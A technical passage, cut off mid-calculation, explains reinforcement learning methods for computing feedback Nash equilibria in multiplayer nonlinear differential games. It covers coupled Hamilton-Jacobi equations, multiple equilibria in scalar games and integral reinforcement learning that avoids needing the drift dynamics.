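# Reinforcement learning for multiplayer nonlinear differential games with partly unknown dynamics

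## Differential games and learning from a partly unknown system

A differential game is a mathematical model in which several players act at the same time on one system whose state follows a differential equation. Each player tries to keep its own cost low, and its choices affect the other players' costs. Economists use these games to study competition between firms and the use of natural resources, and engineers use them for pursuit, missile guidance and machines with more than one controller. Computing good strategies normally requires the system's full equation. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a decision-maker improves its behaviour from the costs it observes, can find such strategies from measurements when part of the equation is unknown.

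### One system, several controllers

Let x be the state, a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and let u_j be the control that player j applies. The usual model is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(x)\,u_j .$$

The function f is the drift dynamics, the way the system moves when no player acts. The functions g_j are the input dynamics, which determine how strongly and in what direction each control pushes the state. The controls enter linearly, but f and the g_j may be nonlinear in x. The survey *Optimal and Autonomous Control Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiumarsi, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2018) adds the standard technical conditions: the origin is a resting point, so f(0) = 0; the right-hand side is regular enough that each starting state leads to a single trajectory; and some choice of controls can bring the system to rest.

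A car with several safety systems is a concrete case. Pooyafar (2022), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Vehicle Dynamic Control*, treated the actuators of one car as players. One controller adds a small correction to the driver's steering angle. A second turns the car by braking the wheels unevenly, which produces a "yaw moment" about the vertical axis, and a third resists body roll through an active anti-roll bar. In the simplest model of cornering, which merges the left and right wheels into one, the rate ω at which the car turns obeys

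$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\frac{aC_f - bC_r}{I V}\,v \;-\; \frac{a^2C_f + b^2C_r}{I V}\,\omega \;+\; \frac{aC_f}{I}\,\delta \;+\; \frac{1}{I}\,M .$$

Here v is the sideways velocity, V the forward speed and I the car's rotational inertia. The lengths a and b run from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, and C_f and C_r measure how stiffly the tyres on each axle resist sliding. The steering correction is δ and the yaw moment is M. The terms in v and ω are the drift, which governs how the car turns when both controls are zero. The factors aC_f/I and 1/I are the input dynamics.

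Each player i pays a running cost at every moment,

$$r_i(x,u_1,\dots,u_N) = Q_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j^{T} R_{ij}\, u_j ,$$

and wants to keep the total from now until the end of time as low as possible. Q_i penalises distance from the target. For the steering controller it could weigh errors in heading and lateral position, and for the anti-roll controller the roll angle and its rate of change. The matrix R_ii prices player i's own effort and has to be positive definite, since otherwise a player could use unlimited control for nothing. R_ij, which may be zero, is the price player i attaches to player j's effort. With an infinite horizon the strategies need not depend on the clock, but the total stays finite only if the state and the controls die away fast enough.

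The modeller chooses what to treat as a player. *Linear Quadratic Game Theory Approach to Optimal Preview Control* (Tamaddoni, Taheri and Ahmadian, 2011) treats the human driver as one player and the car's stability controller as the other, over a finite horizon. Both vehicle studies used linear models with known coefficients to compute the strategies, then tested them in simulation on nonlinear models. Pooyafar compared the game-based design with controllers that did not account for one another, and found lower control effort and better tracking in some manoeuvres but not all.

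### Strategies, values and equilibrium

A feedback strategy is a rule u_i = μ_i(x) that sets the control from the current state, whereas an open-loop plan fixes the control in advance as a function of time. The two give the same cost for a single player on a system without noise, but not for several players. If the brake controller reacts to the state, a change in steering alters the state, which alters the braking and therefore the steering controller's own future cost. If the braking follows a fixed plan, the steering controller has no such reaction to account for.

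Once every player's strategy is fixed, each starting state determines one trajectory and one total cost for each player. The value function V_i(x) is player i's total future cost from the current state x under these strategies. It depends on every player's strategy, not only on player i's own strategy μ_i.

A set of strategies is an admissible policy if it is continuous, applies no control at the origin, stabilises the system and gives every player a finite cost. Admissibility is a property of the whole set, because a steering rule that keeps the car steady with one braking rule may fail to do so with another.

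A feedback Nash equilibrium is an admissible set of strategies μ_1*, …, μ_N* from which no player gains by deviating alone. For every player i and every state x,

$$V_i(x;\,\mu_i^*,\mu_{-i}^*) \;\le\; V_i(x;\,\mu_i,\mu_{-i}^*)$$

for every alternative μ_i that keeps the set admissible, where μ_{-i}* stands for the strategies of everyone else. The definition is silent about joint deviations, so all the players might do better by changing together. Nor need the equilibrium be unique. Kamalapurkar, Klotz and Dixon (2013), in *Concurrent learning-based online approximate feedback-Nash equilibrium solution*, point out that when players may condition on the whole history of the state, there can be infinitely many Nash equilibria. That is one reason for restricting attention to functions of the current state, and even then a game can have several equilibria. The equilibrium value functions satisfy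 a system of partial differential equations, the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations, with one equation per player.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss equals the other's gain. Control engineers use this form for worst-case design, treating the controller as one player and an imaginary opponent who picks the most damaging disturbance as the other. In a nonzero-sum game, one player's loss need not equal another's gain. The car's steering and brake controllers play a nonzero-sum game, since neither benefits from a skid. Vamvoudakis and Lewis (2011), in *Multi-player non-zero-sum games*, value the nonzero-sum form because the same cost functions can include both shared and selfish aims.

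### What the players do not know

"Partial knowledge" could mean several things, and methods that cope with one kind of ignorance may be useless against another.

Under unknown drift, the players know the input dynamics g_j but not f. *Data-Driven Integral Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses "partially unknown dynamics" in this sense for two players on a linear system. *Optimal Asymptotic Tracking Control for Nonzero-Sum Differential Game Systems* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption for any number of players on a nonlinear system, and also requires each g_j to be bounded. In the car example, rain lowers the tyre stiffnesses C_f and C_r, which changes the drift but not the factor 1/I on the brake controller's moment, so the assumption describes that controller well. Rain also changes the factor aC_f/I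 on the steering correction, so the assumption is an idealisation for the steering controller.

When the dynamics are fully unknown, the players know neither f nor the g_j. *Off-Policy Integral Reinforcement Learning Method* handles this case by learning about one set of strategies from data that another set generated. Guo, Li and Song (2026) address unknown dynamics in games on a network in *Actor–critic–identifier reinforcement learning with gradient-based integral concurrent learning*.

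Unknown costs are a different problem from unknown dynamics, because even a player with a perfect model of the system may not know what the others are trying to achieve. One line of work has each player estimate the others' costs during the game, as in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025). Another, the inverse game, looks for costs that would explain observed behaviour, as in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026).

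Most papers assume that the drift is unknown, the input dynamics and costs are known, and the full state is measured. Assuming known costs is harmless when one engineer wrote every Q_i and R_ij, but doubtful when a player is human. Measuring the full state can also be difficult. For example, the feedback strategies defined above need a car's sideways velocity v as an input, but ordinary cars have no cheap sensor for it.

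### Learning with one decision-maker

The learning methods for games grew out of methods for a single player, which are easiest to see in discrete time. At step k the system moves from x_k to x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k) and the player pays c(x_k, u_k). The value of a fixed strategy μ then satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(x_k) = c(x_k,\mu(x_k)) + V(x_{k+1}) .$$

Policy iteration alternates two operations. Policy evaluation solves this equation for the value of the current strategy. Policy improvement then replaces the strategy by one that picks, in each state, the control with the smallest sum of immediate cost and value at the next state. Value iteration never fully evaluates any strategy. It starts from a guess V_0 and repeats

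$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min_u \,\bigl[\,c(x,u) + V_k(F(x,u))\,\bigr] .$$

*Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) proves that both methods converge for deterministic problems with nonnegative costs, provided that strategies which reach a cost-free target in finite time can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. Policy iteration then produces values that decrease monotonically to the optimal cost. Value iteration converges to it from any starting guess that is zero on the target and nowhere below the optimal cost, and from lower guesses under an extra compactness condition.

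Bertsekas also gives a two-state example in which the condition fails. In state 1 the player can stay at cost 0 or move to the target, state 0, at cost 1. Always staying is optimal, with a total cost of 0. Suppose policy iteration starts from "move", whose value in state 1 is 1. In the improvement step, moving has cost 1 + 0, while staying once and then following the old strategy has cost 0 + 1. Because the two tie, the algorithm may never leave the worse strategy.

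Continuous time removes the next step on which all this rests. As the interval between decisions shrinks to zero, the Bellman equation for a fixed strategy becomes

$$0 = r(x,\mu(x)) + \nabla V(x)^{T}\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\mu(x)\bigr) .$$

In discrete time, a learner can measure x_{k+1} and evaluate a strategy without knowing F. In continuous time, the equation for evaluating a strategy contains f, so evaluation seems to require a model. The equation for the optimum, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, is a nonlinear partial differential equation whose solution may not be differentiable. Bertsekas notes that this happens even in the problem of steering a second-order linear system to the origin in minimum time.

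Continuous time also has an advantage. The improvement step has an explicit answer,

$$\mu'(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}R^{-1}g(x)^{T}\nabla V(x),$$

which contains g but not f. In discrete time the corresponding formula involves the gradient of V at the next state, which itself depends on the control under choice. The drift therefore matters only for evaluation, and integral reinforcement learning removes it there by accumulating the measured cost over a short time interval. This division of labour explains why unknown drift with known input dynamics became the standard assumption.

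When policy iteration for one player starts from a stabilising strategy, no step increases the cost. If V is the value function of the old strategy μ, then the expression r + ∇Vᵀ(f + gu) equals zero under μ. The new strategy μ′ minimises this expression over u, so under μ′ it is zero or negative. Along any trajectory that μ′ produces, V therefore falls at least as fast as cost accumulates, and the total cost of μ′ from a state x cannot exceed V(x).

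A one-dimensional example shows how quickly policy iteration converges. Take dx/dt = x + u, which moves away from the origin when u = 0, with running cost x² + u². For k > 1, the strategy u = −kx has value px², where p = (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)), and the improved gain is k′ = p. Starting from k = 5, the successive values of p are 3.25, 2.569, 2.422 and 2.4142. The optimum is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4142.

The starting strategy has to be stabilising. With k = 0.5, the controlled state still grows, so the true cost is infinite, but the algebraic formula gives p = −1.25. Further rounds give −0.569, then −0.422, and converge to 1 − √2 ≈ −0.414. The resulting strategy, u = +0.414x, pushes the state away from the origin faster than doing nothing would. For linear systems with quadratic costs and one player, Kleinman proved in 1968 that the iteration converges to the optimum from any stabilising linear strategy.

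Value iteration also has a continuous-time counterpart, which integrates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation in time. In the example it becomes dp/ds = 1 + 2p − p², where s measures the progress of the computation. Starting from p = 0, which means no control, p rises to the same 2.4142. The method does not need a stabilising initial strategy. However, the strategy u = −px leaves the system unstable until p passes 1, so applying the intermediate strategies to a real machine could be dangerous.

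### From pursuit games to adaptive dynamic programming

Rufus Isaacs began the formal theory of differential games in a series of RAND Corporation memoranda between 1954 and 1956, and published a book on it in 1965. His games were mostly zero-sum contests between a pursuer and an evader, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-sum differential games*, extended the theory to N players with different costs. Without the zero-sum condition, it was no longer obvious what should count as a solution, and they discussed three candidates. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone. A minimax strategy guards against the worst the other players could do. A set of strategies is noninferior if no other set is better for every player at once. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, all three can be found by solving ordinary matrix differential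 equations.

For the next four decades, methods for computing Nash equilibria worked offline and used a complete model. Meanwhile, computer scientists developed reinforcement learning methods, including Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning (1988) and Christopher Watkins's Q-learning (1989), for problems with finitely many states and actions. Control engineers adopted these ideas as adaptive dynamic programming, which approximates the optimal value function forward in time from measured data instead of computing it backward from a model. In 2009, Vrabie, Pastravanu, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf published a version of policy iteration for one player on a continuous-time linear system that does not require knowing the drift.

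Within two years, Vrabie and Lewis (2010) extended this work to games. In *Integral Reinforcement Learning for online computation of feedback Nash strategies*, two players on a linear system learn their values from measured costs and update their strategies in turn. Vrabie and Lewis's longer account, *Integral Reinforcement Learning for Finding Online the Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, explains that this avoids separate experiments to identify the drift, as well as errors in the equilibrium caused by a drift model that differs from the real system. In 2011, Vamvoudakis and Lewis handled nonlinear nonzero-sum games using two neural networks per player, one for its value and one for its strategy. They assumed that the players know the dynamics, and wrote out the convergence proof for two players. The same year, Vamvoudakis, Vrabie and Lewis (2011), in *Online Learning Algorithm for Zero-Sum Games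 with Integral Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to know the drift in a nonlinear zero-sum game.

By the end of 2011, there were learning methods for linear nonzero-sum games with unknown drift, for nonlinear nonzero-sum games with known dynamics, and for nonlinear zero-sum games with unknown drift. None of them covered nonlinear nonzero-sum games with unknown drift.

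## The equations that define the equilibrium

Methods that use a full model and methods that learn without a model of the drift both look for a solution of the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations. These equations determine how many equilibria a game has, which limits the convergence guarantees a learning method can have.

### One equation per player

Suppose that every player j follows a fixed strategy μ_j and that player i's value function V_i is differentiable. As the state moves along its trajectory, V_i falls at exactly the rate at which player i pays, since a cost already paid no longer lies ahead. By the chain rule,

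$$0 = r_i(x,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N) + \nabla V_i(x)^{T}\Bigl(f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(x)\mu_j(x)\Bigr), \qquad V_i(0)=0 .$$

Here ∇V_i is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of V_i with respect to the components of the state. Putting arbitrary controls in place of the strategies on the right-hand side gives player i's Hamiltonian,

$$H_i = r_i(x,u_1,\dots,u_N) + \Bigl(f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(x)u_j\Bigr)^{T}\nabla V_i ,$$

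which adds what player i pays now to the rate at which its future cost changes. If some control u_i made H_i negative while the others kept to their strategies, player i could use it for a short while and lower its total cost. In equilibrium, therefore, μ_i(x) minimises H_i over u_i, and the minimum is zero.

Only the terms u_iᵀR_ii u_i + ∇V_iᵀg_i u_i depend on u_i. Because R_ii is positive definite, their sum has a single lowest point, where the derivative 2R_ii u_i + g_iᵀ∇V_i vanishes:

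$$u_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}R_{ii}^{-1}g_i(x)^{T}\nabla V_i(x) .$$

As in the single-player case, the drift does not appear in a player's equilibrium policy, and neither do the other players' input dynamics. A player that has learned its own value function therefore needs only its own g_i to compute its control.

Inserting all N strategies into H_i = 0 gives the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations, one for each i:

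$$0 = Q_i + \nabla V_i^{T}f - \tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla V_i^{T}g_jR_{jj}^{-1}g_j^{T}\nabla V_j + \tfrac14\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla V_j^{T}g_jR_{jj}^{-1}R_{ij}R_{jj}^{-1}g_j^{T}\nabla V_j .$$

With one player, the two sums combine into −¼∇VᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V, and the equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. With several players, each j ≠ i contributes one coupling term to each sum. The term in the first sum equals ∇V_iᵀg_jμ_j, the effect of player j's control on the motion of the state, as valued by player i. The term in the second sum equals μ_jᵀR_ijμ_j, the penalty player i places on player j's control effort. When R_ij = 0, the second term disappears but the first remains, so the players are still coupled through the state. *Approximate N-Player Nonzero-Sum Game Solution for an Uncertain Continuous Nonlinear System* (Johnson, Kamalapurkar and colleagues, 2015) prints the index i in place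 of j on the gradients, which is evidently a slip because it would leave N separate equations.

A differentiable solution of the equations is also enough for an equilibrium, provided that the resulting strategies μ_j* stabilise the system. Let the others keep their strategies while player i tries any control u_i that still brings the state to the origin. Since H_i is quadratic in u_i and reaches its minimum of zero at μ_i*,

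$$r_i + \frac{dV_i}{dt} = (u_i-\mu_i^*)^{T}R_{ii}(u_i-\mu_i^*) .$$

Integrating over time from the starting state x_0 gives

$$\text{player } i\text{'s total cost} = V_i(x_0) + \int_0^{\infty}(u_i-\mu_i^*)^{T}R_{ii}(u_i-\mu_i^*)\,dt .$$

The integral is never negative, so player i cannot gain by deviating, and it gives the exact price of any deviation.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

When f(x) = Ax, each g_j is a constant matrix B_j and the state cost is xᵀQ_i x, a natural guess is V_i = xᵀP_i x with a symmetric matrix P_i. Its gradient is 2P_i x, so the strategies are linear, u_i = −K_i x with K_i = R_ii⁻¹B_iᵀP_i. The partial differential equations then reduce to the coupled Riccati equations,

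$$0 = A_c^{T}P_i + P_iA_c + Q_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N}K_j^{T}R_{ij}K_j, \qquad A_c = A - \sum_{j=1}^{N}B_jK_j .$$

The matrix A_c governs the system when all the players act. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* treats a version with noise. It proves that positive definite matrices P_i that solve its equations give a linear feedback Nash equilibrium with costs x_0ᵀP_i x_0, and that every linear feedback Nash equilibrium yields a stabilising solution. Its equations reduce to those above when the noise terms are zero.

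For the two-state cornering model of a car with a steering and a braking player, the unknowns are two symmetric 2×2 matrices, which together have six independent entries and satisfy six quadratic equations. The players' equations must be solved together because A_c contains the matrices P_j of all the players.

### Zero-sum games need only one equation

In a two-player zero-sum game, r_2 = −r_1 and therefore V_2 = −V_1. Player 2's equation is player 1's multiplied by −1, and one unknown function V remains. In worst-case design the controller u typically pays Q + uᵀRu − γ²dᵀd, where d is the disturbance and the number γ sets how expensive disturbances are for the opponent. The opponent's best disturbance is d = g_2ᵀ∇V/(2γ²), and the single equation is

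$$0 = Q + \nabla V^{T}f - \tfrac14\nabla V^{T}g_1R^{-1}g_1^{T}\nabla V + \tfrac{1}{4\gamma^2}\nabla V^{T}g_2g_2^{T}\nabla V .$$

The reduction matters for theory as well as for computation. In *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Priuli point out that single equations of this kind have a comparison principle, a rule for ordering two solutions, from which existence and stability follow in great generality. These solutions, called viscosity solutions, may have kinks. They have no general counterpart for the systems of equations that nonzero-sum games produce, for which Bressan and Priuli knew of no general existence or uniqueness theorem.

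### A scalar game with one equilibrium or three

The smallest nonzero-sum example already has the main difficulty. Let the state be a single number with dx/dt = ax + u_1 + u_2, and let each player pay qx² + u_i² with q > 0. With V_i = p_i x², the strategies are u_i = −p_i x and the coupled equations become

$$q + 2ap_1 - p_1^2 - 2p_1p_2 = 0, \qquad q + 2ap_2 - p_2^2 - 2p_1p_2 = 0 .$$

The controlled state obeys dx/dt = (a − p_1 − p_2)x, so an equilibrium needs p_1 + p_2 > a. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

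$$(p_1-p_2)(2a-p_1-p_2) = 0 .$$

Either the players behave alike or their gains p_1 and p_2 add up to 2a.

If p_1 = p_2 = p, then 3p² − 2ap − q = 0. Only the larger root, p = (a + √(a² + 3q))/3, stabilises the system. If p_1 + p_2 = 2a, the gains are a + √(a² − q) and a − √(a² − q). These are real and different only when a² > q, and they stabilise the system only when a > 0. The game therefore has one equilibrium in linear strategies when a ≤ √q and three when a > √q.

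For a = −1 and q = 5, the state returns to zero even without control, and the only stabilising solution is p_1 = p_2 = 1. The other real solution, p_1 = p_2 = −5/3, would make the state grow. For a = 5 and q = 9, the uncontrolled state grows quickly and there are three equilibria: (9, 1), (1, 9) and about (4.07, 4.07). The table gives the costs from x = 1, along with two benchmarks for the same game.

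| a = 5, q = 9, start at x = 1 | Gains | Controlled state | Player 1 pays | Player 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stabilises | 9 and 1 | dx/dt = −5x | 9 | 1 |
| Player 2 stabilises | 1 and 9 | dx/dt = −5x | 1 | 9 |
| Both share the work | 4.07 each | dx/dt = −3.14x | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Nash equilibrium in fixed plans | 5.78 each | dx/dt = −6.56x | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Lowest joint cost | 6.41 each | dx/dt = −7.81x | 3.20 | 3.20 |

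In the first equilibrium, player 1 stabilises the system. Player 2's gain of 1 leaves player 1 facing dx/dt = 4x + u_1, which is unstable without player 1's control. Bringing the state back to zero would require an effort cost of at least 8 even if q were zero, and with q = 9 player 1's minimum total cost is 9. Player 2 faces dx/dt = −4x + u_2, which is already stable, so player 2 needs little control effort. Both players bear the same state cost of 0.9, but player 1's effort cost is 8.1 and player 2's is 0.1. Player 1 would prefer the mirror-image equilibrium, but cannot reach it by changing only its own strategy.

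All three equilibria have a higher total cost than cooperation. In the shared equilibrium, each player does less than is jointly best because it knows the other will react to whatever part of the state remains. If the players commit to plans in advance, they can no longer react, and the total cost falls almost to the joint minimum. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) gives the formulas behind both benchmark rows and proves that the scalar game in fixed plans has exactly one Nash equilibrium. It measures inefficiency by the "price of anarchy", the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest joint cost. Here the price of anarchy is 10/6.41, or about 1.56. Player 2 still has no reason to give up the first equilibrium for cooperation, since its cost would rise from 1 to 3.20.

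### How many equilibria a linear game can have

*The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations* (Engwerda, 1999) solves the scalar game for N players with dx/dt = ax + Σb_i u_i and costs q_i x² + r_i u_i². When every q_i and r_i is positive, the coupled Riccati equations have between one and 2^N − 1 positive solutions, and each gives a feedback Nash equilibrium. If the numbers b_i²q_i/r_i all differ, there are exactly 2^N − 1 positive solutions for every sufficiently large a. The number of solutions can fall as a grows, and in a three-player example it goes from one to three, back to one, and then up again.

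Adding players can make a single equilibrium more likely. For N identical players with b_i = r_i = 1, Engwerda's equations have several solutions only when a is at least √((2N − 3)q). With q = 9, that threshold is 3 for two players and about 5.2 for three, so the game with a = 5 has lopsided equilibria with two players but not with three. Başar and Zhu conclude that the equilibrium is unique if a = 0, or if there are so many players that, whichever one is left out, the others could stabilise the system.

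Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, found a similar pattern in discrete time, using a method that computes every linear equilibrium of a scalar game. Their seven-player games had between 1 and 127 (2⁷ − 1) equilibria, with the most when the players had similar costs. The computation grows as 2^N for N players, so the method suits only moderate numbers of players. Because their games discount future costs, an equilibrium can have finite cost for everyone even if the state grows, as long as the discount shrinks costs faster than the state increases them. Without discounting, a positive state cost rules this out.

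When the state has several dimensions, even linear equilibria can form a continuum. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium in discrete-time LQ games* (2025) constructs one in discrete time by placing two scalar equilibria along perpendicular directions and rotating them. The same construction works for the scalar game above. Let the state be a point in the plane, with dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 and costs 9|x|² + |u_i|². For any axis through the origin, suppose player 1 uses gain 9 along the axis and gain 1 across it, while player 2 does the reverse. The equilibrium equations then separate into the two directions, and the gains solve them in each. Since rotation leaves the dynamics and costs unchanged, each axis gives a different equilibrium.

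These counts cover only linear strategies. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, the players can also swap roles when the state crosses a chosen point c > 0. Player 1 uses gain 9 above c and gain 1 below it, and player 2 does the opposite. The state still follows dx/dt = −5x, the coupled equations hold on both sides of c, and the deviation argument above still holds even though both value functions have a kink at c. Every choice of c therefore gives another equilibrium. If strategies must be continuous, as the definition of an admissible policy requires, the roles can change only at x = 0. There are then three choices of gains on each side of zero, which give nine equilibria, only three of them linear. In *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Nguyen (2016) similarly prove that one-dimensional linear-quadratic games with discounted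 costs generally have either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many.

### What is known for nonlinear games

Smooth value functions can fail to exist in very simple systems. *Multi-player non-zero-sum games* warns of this for a scalar system bilinear in input and state, meaning that the control multiplies the state. Take dx/dt = x(u_1 + u_2), with each player paying x² + u_i². The coupled equations reduce to

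$$0 = x^2\Bigl(1 - \tfrac14 (V_i')^2 - \tfrac12 V_1'V_2'\Bigr), \qquad i = 1, 2,$$

where V_i′ is the derivative of V_i. The solution with nonnegative costs is V_1 = V_2 = (2/√3)|x|, which has a kink at the origin, the very state that the players are trying to reach. Near the origin, a smooth approximation such as a polynomial cannot match its slope.

Bressan and Priuli treated existence and uniqueness directly, for two players, a one-dimensional state and no drift. The state obeys dx/dt = u_1 + u_2, and each player minimises the integral of e^(−t)[h_i(x) + u_i²/2], where h_i is a smooth function with bounded slope. The discount adds V_i to the left-hand side of the equations, which become

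$$V_i = h_i(x) - V_1'V_2' - \tfrac12 (V_i')^2, \qquad i = 1, 2 .$$

This system generally has infinitely many solutions, many of them spurious. If h_1 = h_2 = 0, for example, both players can achieve zero cost by doing nothing, so the true value functions are zero. But V_1 = −x²/2 and V_2 = 0 also satisfy the equations, even though the true V_1 cannot be negative because the cost is never negative. Bressan and Priuli therefore call a solution admissible only if it grows at most linearly and has kinks only where trajectories move away from them. They prove that every admissible solution gives a feedback Nash equilibrium.

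Whether the admissible solution is unique depends on how the players' interests relate:

- If both state costs increase with x, at slopes between two positive bounds, an admissible solution exists. It is unique if the slopes vary little enough.
- If the players want to move the state in opposite directions, with nearly constant slopes κ_1 < 0 < κ_2, there is exactly one admissible solution as long as κ_1 + κ_2 ≠ 0 and the variation in the slopes is small enough.
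- If the opposition is exact, with h_1 = −κx and h_2 = κx, there are infinitely many. In one of them the players push against each other with equal force and the state stands still. In the others, the force that each player applies varies periodically with x.

These theorems are far from the games in learning papers, because the theorems assume no drift and the learning papers usually assume state costs that grow quadratically. Bressan and Nguyen study a closer case, a one-dimensional game with linear dynamics and discounted quadratic costs. They show that after a small nonlinear perturbation, the game still has an equilibrium near each original one. This supports using linear-quadratic solutions as a guide to mildly nonlinear games, but only in one dimension.

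The known results in higher dimensions are mostly negative. Bressan and Shen (2004), in *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games*, showed that, for two players, computing the value functions backward from a final time is generically ill posed, meaning that tiny changes in the final costs can drastically change the answer. Cacace, Cristiani and Falcone (2010), in *Numerical Approximation of Nash Equilibria for a Class of Non-Cooperative Differential Games*, knew of no theoretical results for their infinite-horizon system beyond one dimension and instead computed approximate equilibria on a grid. For one player or a zero-sum game, each round of this kind of computation provably shrinks the error by a fixed factor, but the proof does not carry over to Nash equilibria.

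### What "the Nash solution" can mean in a learning paper

Johnson and colleagues write that a unique Nash equilibrium is "generally not expected". They then assume differentiable value functions and prove that the learned strategies approach a neighbourhood of "the optimal solutions". *Multi-player non-zero-sum games* likewise refers to convergence to "the Nash solution". If a game has several equilibria, these phrases can only refer to one solution that the proof has fixed in advance.

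In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, a method that adjusts its value estimates only when the coupled equations have an error will stay at (1, 9) or (9, 1) if it starts there, because the error is zero at both points. No theorem can therefore guarantee that such a method converges to (9, 1) from every start. A valid guarantee has to assume a unique equilibrium, restrict the starting point, or cover only convergence to a neighbourhood large enough to contain all three equilibria.

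If the learned value functions satisfy the coupled equations and the learned strategies stabilise the system, the players have reached a feedback Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily an efficient or fair one. These conditions must be checked for all the strategies together. If the players learn separately and each settles on the equilibrium in which the other stabilises the system, both use gain 1. The state then follows dx/dt = 3x and grows without limit, even though each strategy belongs to an equilibrium.

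## Using measured costs in place of the unknown drift

In policy iteration, only the evaluation step involves the drift f(x). Integral reinforcement learning carries out that step with measured states and costs instead.

### The integral Bellman equation

Suppose that the players hold an admissible set of strategies μ_1, …, μ_N fixed. The differential Bellman equation for player i's value sets r_i + ∇V_iᵀ(f + Σ_j g_jμ_j) equal to zero, and without f no player can compute the sum in brackets. Along an actual trajectory, however, that sum is the velocity dx/dt, and its product with the gradient is the rate at which V_i changes:

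$$\frac{d}{dt}V_i(x(t)) = -\,r_i\bigl(x(t),\mu_1(x(t)),\dots,\mu_N(x(t))\bigr) .$$

Integrating both sides from t to t + T gives the integral Bellman equation,

$$V_i(x(t)) = \int_t^{t+T} r_i\bigl(x(\tau),\mu_1(x(\tau)),\dots,\mu_N(x(\tau))\bigr)\,d\tau + V_i(x(t+T)) .$$

The equation no longer contains the drift or any of the input dynamics. They still affect the data, because they determine the state at time t + T and the cost that builds up on the way, but the player measures both. The equation is exact for every T > 0. A player could also remove f by estimating dx/dt from successive state readings, but differentiation amplifies sensor noise.

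If a continuous function V_i satisfies the integral equation at every state for one fixed T, and V_i(0) = 0, then V_i is the value function. Applying the equation m times gives V_i(x(t)) as the cost from t to t + mT plus V_i(x(t + mT)). As m grows, the state approaches the origin and the last term vanishes, so V_i(x(t)) equals the total cost.

This argument requires stabilising strategies. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, gains of 2 for both players give dx/dt = x, so the state grows and the true costs are infinite. The integral equation with V = px² still has a solution, p = −6.5. For a linear system with positive definite Q_i, a theorem of Lyapunov gives a test for stability: if the equation has a solution P_i, then P_i is positive definite exactly when the strategies stabilise the system.

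The integral equation came from single-player problems. *Adaptive Optimal Control Algorithm for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems Based on Policy Iteration* (Vrabie and Lewis, 2008) used it for nonlinear systems and tested it in simulation on one linear and one nonlinear example. The method in *Adaptive optimal control for continuous-time linear systems based on policy iteration* (Vrabie, Pastravanu and colleagues, 2009) is also based on this equation.

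### Policy iteration for N players

With several players, each one keeps its own account of costs while all of them share the same trajectory.

1. The players start from strategies μ_1⁽⁰⁾, …, μ_N⁽⁰⁾ that are jointly admissible, with k = 0.
2. They apply the strategies μ_j⁽ᵏ⁾ and record the state at times t_0, t_1, …, t_M, spaced T apart. Player i also accumulates its own cost c_{i,m} over each interval from t_m to t_{m+1}.
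3. Player i fits a function V_i⁽ᵏ⁾, with V_i⁽ᵏ⁾(0) = 0, to the M equations V_i⁽ᵏ⁾(x(t_m)) − V_i⁽ᵏ⁾(x(t_{m+1})) = c_{i,m} by least squares.
4. All players switch at the same moment to the improved strategies

$$\mu_i^{(k+1)}(x) = -\tfrac12 R_{ii}^{-1}g_i(x)^{T}\nabla V_i^{(k)}(x) .$$

5. They increase k by one and return to step 2, until the values stop changing.

For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, V_i = xᵀP_i x, and the fit in step 3 is ordinary linear regression. Let x̄ be the list of all products x_1², x_1x_2, …, x_n², and let p_i list the matching entries of P_i, with the off-diagonal ones doubled. Then V_i = x̄ᵀp_i, and each interval supplies one linear equation,

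$$\bigl[\bar x(t_m)-\bar x(t_{m+1})\bigr]^{T}p_i = c_{i,m} .$$

The left-hand bracket depends only on the state, so it is the same for every player. One batch of state readings can therefore be used for all N players, and adding a player adds a column of costs without requiring a longer experiment.

A nonlinear game has no such finite list of unknowns, so the learner approximates V_i, usually with a neural network whose weights take the place of p_i. For this case, *Data-Based Reinforcement Learning for Nonzero-Sum Games With Unknown Drift Dynamics* proves that the data-based iteration is equivalent to policy iteration with a full model, so the data-based version can converge only where the model-based one does.

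### One evaluation by hand

Take the scalar game dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 with running costs 9x² + u_i², and let both players use gain 6. Nobody knows the number 5. The players start at x(0) = 1 and observe x(0.1) ≈ 0.497. Over that tenth of a second each accumulates a cost of about 2.42. With V_i = p_i x², the integral equation becomes

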